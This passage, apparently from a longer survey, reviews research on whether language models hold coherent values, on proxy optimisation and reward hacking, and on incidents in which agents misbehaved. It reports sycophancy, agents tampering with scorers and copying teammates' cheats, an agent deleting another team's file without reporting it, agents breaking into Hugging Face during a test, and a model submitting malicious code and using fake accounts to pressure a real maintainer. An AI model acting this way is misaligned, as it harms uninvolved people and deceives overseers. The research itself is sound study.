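A fitted ranking covers only the outcomes that went into it, and it may not extend sensibly to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by taking 100 outcomes from the earlier experiment and adding three weaker and three stronger versions of each to make a seven-step "ladder". One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to a person feeling happier than ever before. They compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes. If a model would rather give someone mild happiness than save an alligator, it should also choose great happiness over saving the alligator.

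When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, according to the slides for *Incoherent Values?*. They were less consistent when they compared steps with other outcomes. As the steps get better, a model should never become less likely to choose them over the alligator, but on average models met this standard only 59.5% of the time. One version of GLM-4.5 failed it twice on the happiness ladder. Both times, it preferred more happiness to less, less happiness to the alligator, and the alligator to more happiness.

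This standard is strict because the researchers asked each question 20 times, and a single changed answer could make a whole ladder fail. It is lenient in one way, since a model that saved the alligator every time would pass. Chance alone would produce much lower scores, because seven different numbers in random order have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of being in ascending order. These models' preferences have a good deal of structure, but I would not rely on them to predict a choice in a new situation.

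Larger models did not reliably do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 met the standard 41.3% of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did so 54.1% of the time. Reasoning before answering raised these scores to 58.6% and 74.3%. Andrews describes a similar result by Tak and colleagues, who found that models often violated the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, but violated them much less when they reasoned more.

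Andrews suggests that developers could measure such violations and train models to avoid them. They could generate unlimited choice problems and check the answers against each other, without anybody labeling the right ones. This would make models more consistent but would not affect whether they ranked the right things highly. It would also make consistency weaker evidence of underlying values, since developers would have trained for it directly.

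### Must a text predictor be inconsistent?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that no amount of scaling will make a text predictor fully consistent. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Suppose that a model has to choose between three acts, two at a time, and that its probabilities reflect uncertainty about which order of preference is right:

| Order of preference | Probability |
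|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

A comes before B in the first and third orders, which have a total probability of 0.6. B also comes before C with probability 0.6, and C before A with probability 0.6. If the model always gives the likelier answer, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until its money ran out. An agent that gave each act a value and chose the highest could not be exploited this way. Most chatbots also pick their words partly at random, which Goldstein thinks makes the problem worse.

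The example works, but it does not show that such cycles are common. If any one order had a probability above 0.5, the likelier answer would always agree with that order, so there would be no cycle. Goldstein expects text prediction to keep models uncertain, but developers train them further after that stage. In the ladder experiment, the version of GLM-4.5 without this further training met the standard 10.1% of the time, while the trained versions met it more than 70% of the time. His argument seems to describe a pure text predictor better than a finished assistant.

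Goldstein also doubts that inconsistent models have desires. People are inconsistent too, but he thinks we can explain their behaviour as the pursuit of desires, with some noise and bias. He says a language model's behaviour is better explained by the model following its word probabilities. Cappelen and Dever would probably object that this is another "just an X" argument, since a model could follow its word probabilities and also have desires.

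He does allow that a model answering all three questions in the same conversation can keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. The agent would then be the character in that conversation, and it would vanish when the conversation ended. Such a character might have preferences, but it would be hard to say that it cared about anything in Frankfurt's sense, which requires a lasting concern.

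### Preferences in medical and economic decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues studied medical diagnosis, which is closer than questions about alligators to the decisions people might actually give a model. They asked models how likely various conditions were and what they would decide, then worked out which weightings of the possible errors would best explain the decisions. Suppose a model treats patients who it thinks have a 20% chance of a disease, but not those with a 10% chance. By the threshold formula for false positives and false negatives, it is acting as if missing the disease were between four and nine times as bad as treating a healthy person.

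Many of the models were fairly consistent in this sense. But they had significant trouble describing the trade-offs they were making, and adopting different ones when a user asked. So a hospital could not find out a model's priorities just by asking, or assume that an instruction had changed them.

Economists use a similar method to study spending. Andrews describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods at different prices. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 out of 1, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But Wen later found that telling a model to act as an expert, such as an economist, made its choices substantially less consistent.

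### Good deeds and good grammar

A model might also rank outcomes by how well they are worded. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found in *Value Entanglement* that some models confuse different kinds of good, such as morality and good grammar. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and made versions of each with more and more grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one), but for the model Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46.

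On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave a grammar score of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", although the sentence contains no mistakes. Qwen gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

Some of the large commercial models confused morality with price, though none confused it with grammar. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, tended to rate a watch or clock as less valuable when the sentence also mentioned something wicked. Bad grammar and low prices, however, had little effect on moral ratings. In three smaller models, the researchers also found a pattern of activity that tracked moral value. When they reversed it, the models rated grammar and prices more accurately, which suggests that moral information had been interfering with those ratings.

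This is another reason to be careful with the exchange rates. If a nasty subject can lower a model's rating of a sentence's grammar, a word's associations could also affect how the model ranks the people it describes. A later version of the exchange-rate experiment found a large difference between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for the same people. A model could rank such phrases consistently without being inclined to help the people they describe.

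### Does a model work harder for what it prefers?

When a model answers "A", it gives up nothing and nobody is saved. People can also express preferences that have no influence on what they do. A man may sincerely say that saving the rainforest matters more than a new phone, yet never give any money to the cause. On Watson's account, this is a reason to doubt that he really values the rainforest. Effort is better evidence of motivation than a stated choice because it shows that the preference affects more than answers to questions about preferences.

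Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this effect in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced-choice experiment, and the fitted rankings predicted about 94% of held-out answers. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate passages from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three language models acted as judges and compared the results without knowing which outcome had been promised.

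If the preferences had motivated the models, they should have done better work when they could win something they ranked highly. The judges preferred that work 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The models may already have been performing as well as they could, or the judges may have been unable to tell good work from bad. Zhou and Ackerman tested both explanations by changing the prompts in other ways.

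| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome in place of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make the greatest possible effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" in place of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome in place of none | 40.5% |

Urging the models to make an effort had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. The models did worse work when the sponsor would fund something harmful, such as developing weapons against particular ethnic groups. This held even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the models were not simply ignoring what the sponsor would fund.

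An appeal to try harder improved these models' work, so they had not been doing their best. In this they differ from a conscientious translator, who does equally good work whichever charity will benefit. Most people would surely put more effort into an essay if they believed it could save a thousand lives, although Zhou and Ackerman did not test people for comparison.

The result for harmful outcomes also suggests that some preferences may affect what these models do. Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Training may give a model an aversion that affects its work, while most of the ranking inferred from its choices doesn't affect it.

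A model's preferences can matter even if they don't make it work harder. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their pattern of refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. If a charity asked a model where to send its money, a bias toward some countries could do harm.

Other evidence better supports the idea that models have motives. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how motivated they were to do various tasks, then had them choose between pairs of tasks. The models' reports matched their choices. But a model that reports being keen on a task may only be predicting that it will do the task well, which would also explain its choice. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the consequences of success. Their results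 are the stronger evidence about the models they tested, but more capable models may behave differently.

### What each position predicts

The five positions on machine values lead to different expectations for a repeat of the effort experiment with a much more capable model.

People who think every decision system contains someone's values can leave open whether the model would try harder, but they expect its ranking to depend on the people whose writing and judgments went into its training, and to change if the training changes. Mazeika and colleagues found something like this when they trained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on questions it had not seen rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

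Zhou and Ackerman found no extra effort, which is what those who think machines calculate but do not value anything would expect. A different result would not necessarily change their minds, because people write better for causes they believe in, and a model that learned from human writing might imitate this.

If an AI can have its own goals and be indifferent to people, we would expect a capable enough model to work harder for whatever it ranks highly, even if it is bad for people, and to try to keep its goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their preferences, but this finding also came from forced choices, so it does not show that the models would act to prevent such changes.

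If high intelligence brings moral concern with it, more intelligent models should work harder for outcomes that are good for people and show less favouritism between nationalities. The exchange rates did become more equal when models reasoned, and larger models were less favourable to an AI gaining power by force. Developers' training could explain both results, so a better test would use a highly capable model that nobody had trained to be fair or peaceful.

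People who regard care as a way of functioning make no general prediction, because they think the answer depends on how a particular model works. But they can say that a caring model would do better work when someone's welfare depended on it, however the prompt described the situation and even if no judge was going to compare the results.

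## How optimising a proxy can harm the people it was meant to serve

A system can harm people even if nothing motivates it, because it only has to be good at raising a number that doesn't fully measure what they want. Developers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they use a proxy, which is something they can measure instead. A school may use exam results as a proxy for understanding, and a video site may use watch time as a proxy for enjoyment.

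### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government uses it to control the economy. People now apply this idea, known as Goodhart's law, to measures of every kind. Heylighen notes that Donald Campbell, the psychologist who wrote about vicarious selectors, described the same problem in social science. Teachers judged by exam results teach to the test, and scientists judged by the number of papers they publish split their results into partial, repetitive papers.

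David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail like this, and a school exam can illustrate all of them. The pupils with the best marks are partly lucky, so they are usually a little less able than their marks suggest. The link between marks and ability can also hold for ordinary pupils but break down at the extremes, where someone may have practised past papers and learned nothing else. Children from homes full of books get better marks, but the books may not be the cause, so sending every home a crate of books might change very little. Finally, pupils who know how the examiners mark can aim at the marks directly.

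A more powerful search makes these failures more likely. Suppose a system writes several answers to a question and keeps the one that a rater would score highest. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of its answers is wrong but fools the rater into scoring it above any honest answer. With the same rater, a system that tries 10 answers has about a 1% chance of producing such an answer, while a system that tries 10,000 is almost certain to produce one and will then choose it.

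A proxy that tracks the target in ordinary cases may not be safe to maximise. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that some proxies never become harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make outcomes worse. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

### A model with shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when leaving something out of a proxy would make people worse off. In their model, a person gives a robot an objective and the robot changes the world to achieve it. The main assumptions are:

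1. The person values several things, and more of any of them is always better.
2. These things draw on shared resources. Once the resources are fully used, having more of one thing means having less of another.
3. The robot's objective mentions only some of the things the person values.
4. The objective never changes, and the robot pursues it until it can do no better.

If the robot settles into a final state, it will have reduced everything its objective leaves out to the lowest possible level, even if it has no information that anyone valued those things. If any of them were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise something in its objective, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

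Suppose someone has ten units of time to divide between an online service, x, and the rest of their life, y, which includes sleep, work and friends. The true value of their time is √x + √y, but the service optimises only x. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of time spent on either adds less value than the one before, just as the tenth video of the evening is less fun than the first.

| Time on the service (x), which is also the proxy | Rest of life (y) | True value (√x + √y) |
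|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises throughout the table, but the true value rises only until x reaches 5. At first, the service takes time the person wouldn't much miss and gives them something they enjoy, but later it takes time they badly need and gives them little in return. The last unit adds 0.16 to the value of the service and takes 1.00 from the value of the rest of their life.

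Early success is therefore no evidence that further optimisation is safe. If the company surveyed its users when x was 2, 3 and 4, it would correctly find that they were better off each time, with true values of 4.24, 4.38 and 4.45. It might reasonably conclude that more time on the service was good for people, and nothing in its data would show that this was about to stop being true.

The damage in this example is limited, because a life with nothing in it but the service is still worth 3.16. Some things are much worse to lose. If the true value were ln(x) + ln(y), it would be 3.22 at the even split and −2.30 when y had fallen to 0.01, and it would keep falling without limit as y approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases like this. It shows that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off, provided that two conditions hold.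 Pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and the neglected thing must be able to fall far enough. A proxy that named nine out of ten things that people valued wouldn't help much, because the loss of the tenth could outweigh every gain in the other nine.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community, but wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. When the designers optimise only the first two, the total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. With every possible pair of the four as the proxy, people eventually end up worse off than at the start.

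The fourth assumption, that the objective never changes, is the least realistic, since companies often revise their targets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing it helps. In the example with square roots, the company could optimise x until it reached 5 and then stop. More generally, people can keep choosing an objective that covers what they currently care about most, and replace it before it does damage. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't prevent them from changing its objective.

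Another remedy is to stop the robot from touching anything its objective leaves out. Suppose the person spends one unit on the service and four on the rest of their life, and wastes five. A service that could use only the wasted time would raise x to 6 and leave y at 4, for a true value of 4.45, which is almost the best possible. But to tell the robot what to leave alone, engineers would need a full list of what people value, and they didn't have one.

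### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that nobody could optimise to bad effect. They call a proxy hackable if the system could change its behaviour in a way that raised the proxy but lowered the true objective. In symbols, there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

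A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and J is the total reward it earns on average.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is safe, because no plan with a higher score leaves the owner worse off. If it rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Small differences in value can matter too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that counts them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

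The paper's main theorem rules out safe proxies of this kind once the robot can also act at random. If a system can choose any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or gives every policy the same score. The first kind is as hard to write down as the true objective, and the second is useless.

Randomness matters because it lets a system trade one outcome against another in any proportion. Suppose an owner values a clean house at 10, a half-clean house at 5 and a dirty one at 0, and the proxy gives 1 for a clean house and 0 otherwise. If the robot has to do the same thing every day, the proxy never scores a worse result above a better one. But a robot that cleans the whole house one day in ten and otherwise does nothing scores 0.1 on average, while one that cleans half the house every day scores 0. The owner would much prefer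 the second robot, because it is worth 5 a day to them and the first is worth only 1.

If the system has only a limited list of policies to choose from, useful safe proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result, which holds only if the policies on the list differ from each other in more than one way. It also proves that a similar problem affects agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, since they can exploit the model's errors. It finds no comparable guarantee for these agents.

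The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because the definition is so strict that one pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would find them. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, though if it did, its dishwashing score would be a bad guide to the value of what it had done. They stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. But they also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies for nine tasks and found that optimising them caused reward hacking in five. In some experiments the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, as the true value does near the end of the worked example.

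*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more practically. The proxy must correlate with the true objective when a system behaves normally, such as by driving as people typically do. Reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy produces a worse outcome than that normal behaviour. In the square-root example, if people normally spend one unit on the service, hacking begins when x passes 9. Under the stricter definition, the proxy is hackable from the start, because raising x from 5 to 6 increases the proxy but lowers the true value. The practical definition is more useful for deciding whether to switch a system off, but the stricter one is better for judging whether the system can safely be left unsupervised.

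### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to establish when optimisation turns from helpful to harmful. One answer, described in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), is that it depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Suppose a website ranks restaurants by their average rating, which is their true quality plus some error. If the errors are small and some restaurants are outstanding, those at the top of the list will be very good. If a few restaurants, good and bad alike, buy thousands of fake reviews, those at the very top will be the ones that cheated most, and eating there will be no better than choosing at random. If mainly bad restaurants buy reviews, the top of the list will be worse than average. So the most important thing to know about a proxy is how large its rare errors can get, which its average accuracy doesn't show.

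*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an agent that is capable enough and tries to maximise a proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless people specify the proxy in astronomical detail. It also proves that, however little people have told the agent about what they want, there is a proxy that would let it improve on the present state of affairs, as long as they limit its capabilities enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. Similarly, in the worked example, stopping halfway is better than either not starting or finishing.

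*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that employees neglect the parts of a job that don't affect their pay. The paper proves that any optimised AI agent with limited resources will likewise put too little effort into whatever its evaluation doesn't cover. Unlike employers, developers know how their reward model works, so they can calculate beforehand which qualities an agent will neglect and how badly. The paper conjectures that, beyond some level of capability, agents will go from gaming the evaluation to damaging it.

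All these results describe what happens when a system optimises its objective thoroughly. Current language models don't do this, as Zhou and Ackerman found that asking models to try harder improved their work. So the theorems are better evidence about where stronger optimisation would lead than about what a given chatbot will do in the near future.

### Health costs in place of health

The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 shows that a proxy can do a lot of harm without much optimisation. Using predicted costs to find people who needed extra care was understandable, because caring for sick people usually costs more than caring for healthy people, insurance records contain every bill, and the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

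But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The software therefore rated them as less in need. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 on average, compared with 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that without this gap, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the patients enrolled automatically, rather than 17.7%.

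The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then worked together, using the same sort of data and software, and changed only what the software predicted, to a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

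This case is closer to the third assumption of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, that the objective leaves something out, than to Goodhart's law. The objective left out untreated illness. Goodhart's law fits less well because the gap between cost and health was there from the beginning, and optimisation didn't create it. More accurate predictions of cost wouldn't have helped. The case is also encouraging, because the repair was fairly easy once someone had measured the right thing.

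### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot's developers want it to give good answers, but they can only train it on a person's or a model's judgement of its answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that these judgements are a good guide at first because better answers usually get higher scores. Strong optimisation then leads the chatbot to unusual answers that the scorer rarely saw in its own training, and superficial qualities such as confidence and length can dominate the scores of these answers. The chatbot rarely fails completely and instead learns to give answers that look good.

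Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people absurdly. Users posted conversations in which it praised terrible business ideas and someone's decision to give up their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, so the company went ahead with the release.

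The trial didn't reveal the problem because users gave the model the same sort of approval it had learned to win, so their approval couldn't serve as a check on the proxy. Someone with a bad business plan may press thumbs-up on the day and lose their savings the following year, a loss the rating doesn't capture. Flattery has continued since that episode. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes a score for sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% in November 2026.

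### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking is easier to count in agents, because an agent either does the job or finds a way round it. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which it cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

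The rates in early December 2026 ranged from almost none to well over half:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
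| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order of the best models is uncertain (Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too big to be due to chance. All these companies train their models on imperfect proxies, yet some models have rates below 1%, so imperfect proxies don't make frequent cheating inevitable. Developers can evidently do a good deal to reduce it, at least in the situations that Gray Swan tests. But an agent that cheats in 0.8% of its tasks and does 1,000 tasks a day will still cheat about eight times a day.

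How often agents cheat also depends on what they are told and what they see others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, while that record was still empty. Having just been told that passing the tests was enough may excuse these agents, but this is also how a proxy normally replaces a goal. Someone announces what will count, and those doing the work stop pursuing what it was supposed to measure.

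Other agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. Vaid also arranged 256 agents in networks, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A rate measured on single agents, like Gray Swan's, may therefore underestimate cheating by agents that work in groups.

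In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. If so, they had no interest in Hugging Face itself.

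### Badly chosen objectives and wrongly learned goals

A system can pursue the wrong thing because its developers chose the wrong objective, or because it learned a different goal from the one they were rewarding. These two failures look alike from outside but need different fixes.

The video-game programs that moved in circles for points had a badly chosen objective. In a well-known case that Skalse and colleagues mention, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program steering a boat in a racing game for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to hit them without ever finishing the race. The health-cost software also had a badly chosen objective, since it was good at predicting costs but should have been predicting something else.

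Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a wrongly learned goal in 2022. They trained a program to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. The objective had been fine, but getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward during training, and the program had learned to go right. Yudkowsky and Soares had this kind of failure in mind when they compared an AI's goals with people's taste for sucralose.

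Developers can tell the two apart by asking whether the training reward would have scored the bad behaviour highly. If so, as with the boat, they need a better objective. In cases like the coin, where it wouldn't have, a better objective won't help, and they need to train the system in more varied situations so that the wrong goal no longer leads to a high reward. For a language model the answer is often unclear. If a coding agent rewrites the tests so that its program passes, the training may have rewarded passing tests by any means, or it may have punished every such trick that anyone noticed, and the agent learned to avoid getting caught. The second possibility is worse, because closer supervision during training might only teach the agent to hide its cheating better.

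Both failures differ from the problem Spivak complained about in the case of the hospital computer and its recorded heartbeat, which was a lack of concern after the mistake came to light.

### Can a system act against people without representing their interests?

The video service in the worked example has no information about sleep or friendship. From x = 5 onwards, each further gain for the service makes its user worse off. People disagree about whether the service is then acting against the user.

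On one view, an AI can be misaligned without having values of its own, because misalignment is a conflict between its objective and the user's interests. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned, whatever the AI knows or intends. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) compares AI with a human employee, whose interests may conflict with the employer's from the beginning. On this account, an AI has no inherent values, only an objective that people programmed, and a conflict arises because nobody can specify that objective completely and correctly.

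The other answer is that acting against someone means opposing them, which requires some idea of what they want. A river that floods a village isn't against the villagers. On this view, the video service is like the river, and the people to complain about are those who chose its objective. Heylighen sees no motive for harm in language models but still accepts that reward hacking is a real problem.

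The second answer is closer to how people normally talk, and it puts the blame in the right place. But the comparison with a river is misleading for systems that keep learning. Suppose that users of the video service start setting themselves a daily limit, and the company retrains the service every night to increase watching time. If late-night notifications bring people back, the service will send more of them. If people turn the notifications off, it will show more videos that end on a cliffhanger. A river doesn't look for gaps in a villager's wall, but the service does something like that with the users' limits, although it represents nothing about the users except how long they watch. In practice they should treat it as an opponent, whether or not they call it one. The health-cost software was much more like the river, because it didn't adapt to anybody's countermeasures.

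Neither answer quite fits a language model, because it does represent people's interests. It can explain why someone needs sleep, and the agent that deleted the file could probably have said that the other team would be upset. An agent that conceals its cheating may go further and use what it knows about people to keep them from finding out. That is acting against them in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't require ill will, just as a burglar who waits for a family to go on holiday doesn't need to dislike them.

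## Does an AI that knows what is right act on it?

Language models are good at judging right and wrong, at least when asked to rate acts. Cho and colleagues had models rate how moral various acts were, and the ratings from three small models correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98. If knowing what is right were enough to make a system care about it, models like these should also behave well. Strong moral internalists could reply that a model that behaves badly never sincerely judged anything to be wrong. But ratings alone don't show whether a judgment is sincere, so anyone deciding what to trust a model with needs to know how well its answers predict its conduct.

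### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could break into computers by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and that the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

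The worst case involved a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and created fake accounts to pressure them into accepting it. The code was never added to the project, and AISI found no real-world harm.

In the model's favour, Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) says that the instructions had mistakenly put the intended route to the data off limits, and that Mythos 5 tried permitted approaches before it turned to the project. Anthropic still called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen a model manipulate real people in this way before. Mythos 5 could have reported that the task was impossible.

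### What the model said and what it did

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was deceiving as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed this, it was wrong about the facts but perhaps not about ethics. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident.

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the model regularly writes a summary and continues from that. The AISI researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and had it write a summary there. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some replays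 they let the model continue the task while another AI made up realistic responses to its actions, so nothing reached the outside world. In others they asked it questions about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

It took about four clarifications, on average, before Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays.

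The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays, which Järviniemi and colleagues find concerning. It is at least as revealing that the order stopped the other 22 attacks, after 16 pieces of information about a real person had stopped none. The order was added to those clarifications, so it might have worked less well alone. Even so, a system that gave weight to the maintainer's welfare for the maintainer's sake should not have needed the order.

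Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and at most slight in the others.

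#### Convenient mistakes

The researchers also examined the models' reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered plainly invalid. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 cited this in 90% of its answers as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way.

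Every invalid reason Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had made these errors because it lacked ability, some of them should have supported the opposite conclusion. It also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that would let it finish the task influenced how it read the evidence. They suspect that training favoured this kind of reasoning because it helps models complete more tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

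Many of the replays that ended in an attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The share that did ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may leave out things that affected their choices.

### When the thought of harm comes early

Anthropic's own replays seem to contradict AISI's result. According to Bot Mutiny, when Anthropic restarted the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include the thought that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13%.

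Timing probably explains much of the difference. AISI's clarifications reached the model after it had chosen its target and prepared the code, while Anthropic's edit came before the attack began. Once the attack was under way, Anthropic had no more success than AISI. In replays from the middle or end of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped 2% of the time without an edit and 5% of the time when Anthropic edited the record to show that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum".

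The two edits also differed in form. AISI gave the model facts from which it still had to conclude that it should stop, whereas Anthropic put the concern into the model's own reasoning. A model may be much better at acting on a concern already in its reasoning than at raising one when it should. If so, its good answers to direct questions are a poor guide to its conduct, because the questions raise the issue for it.

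### How newer models differed

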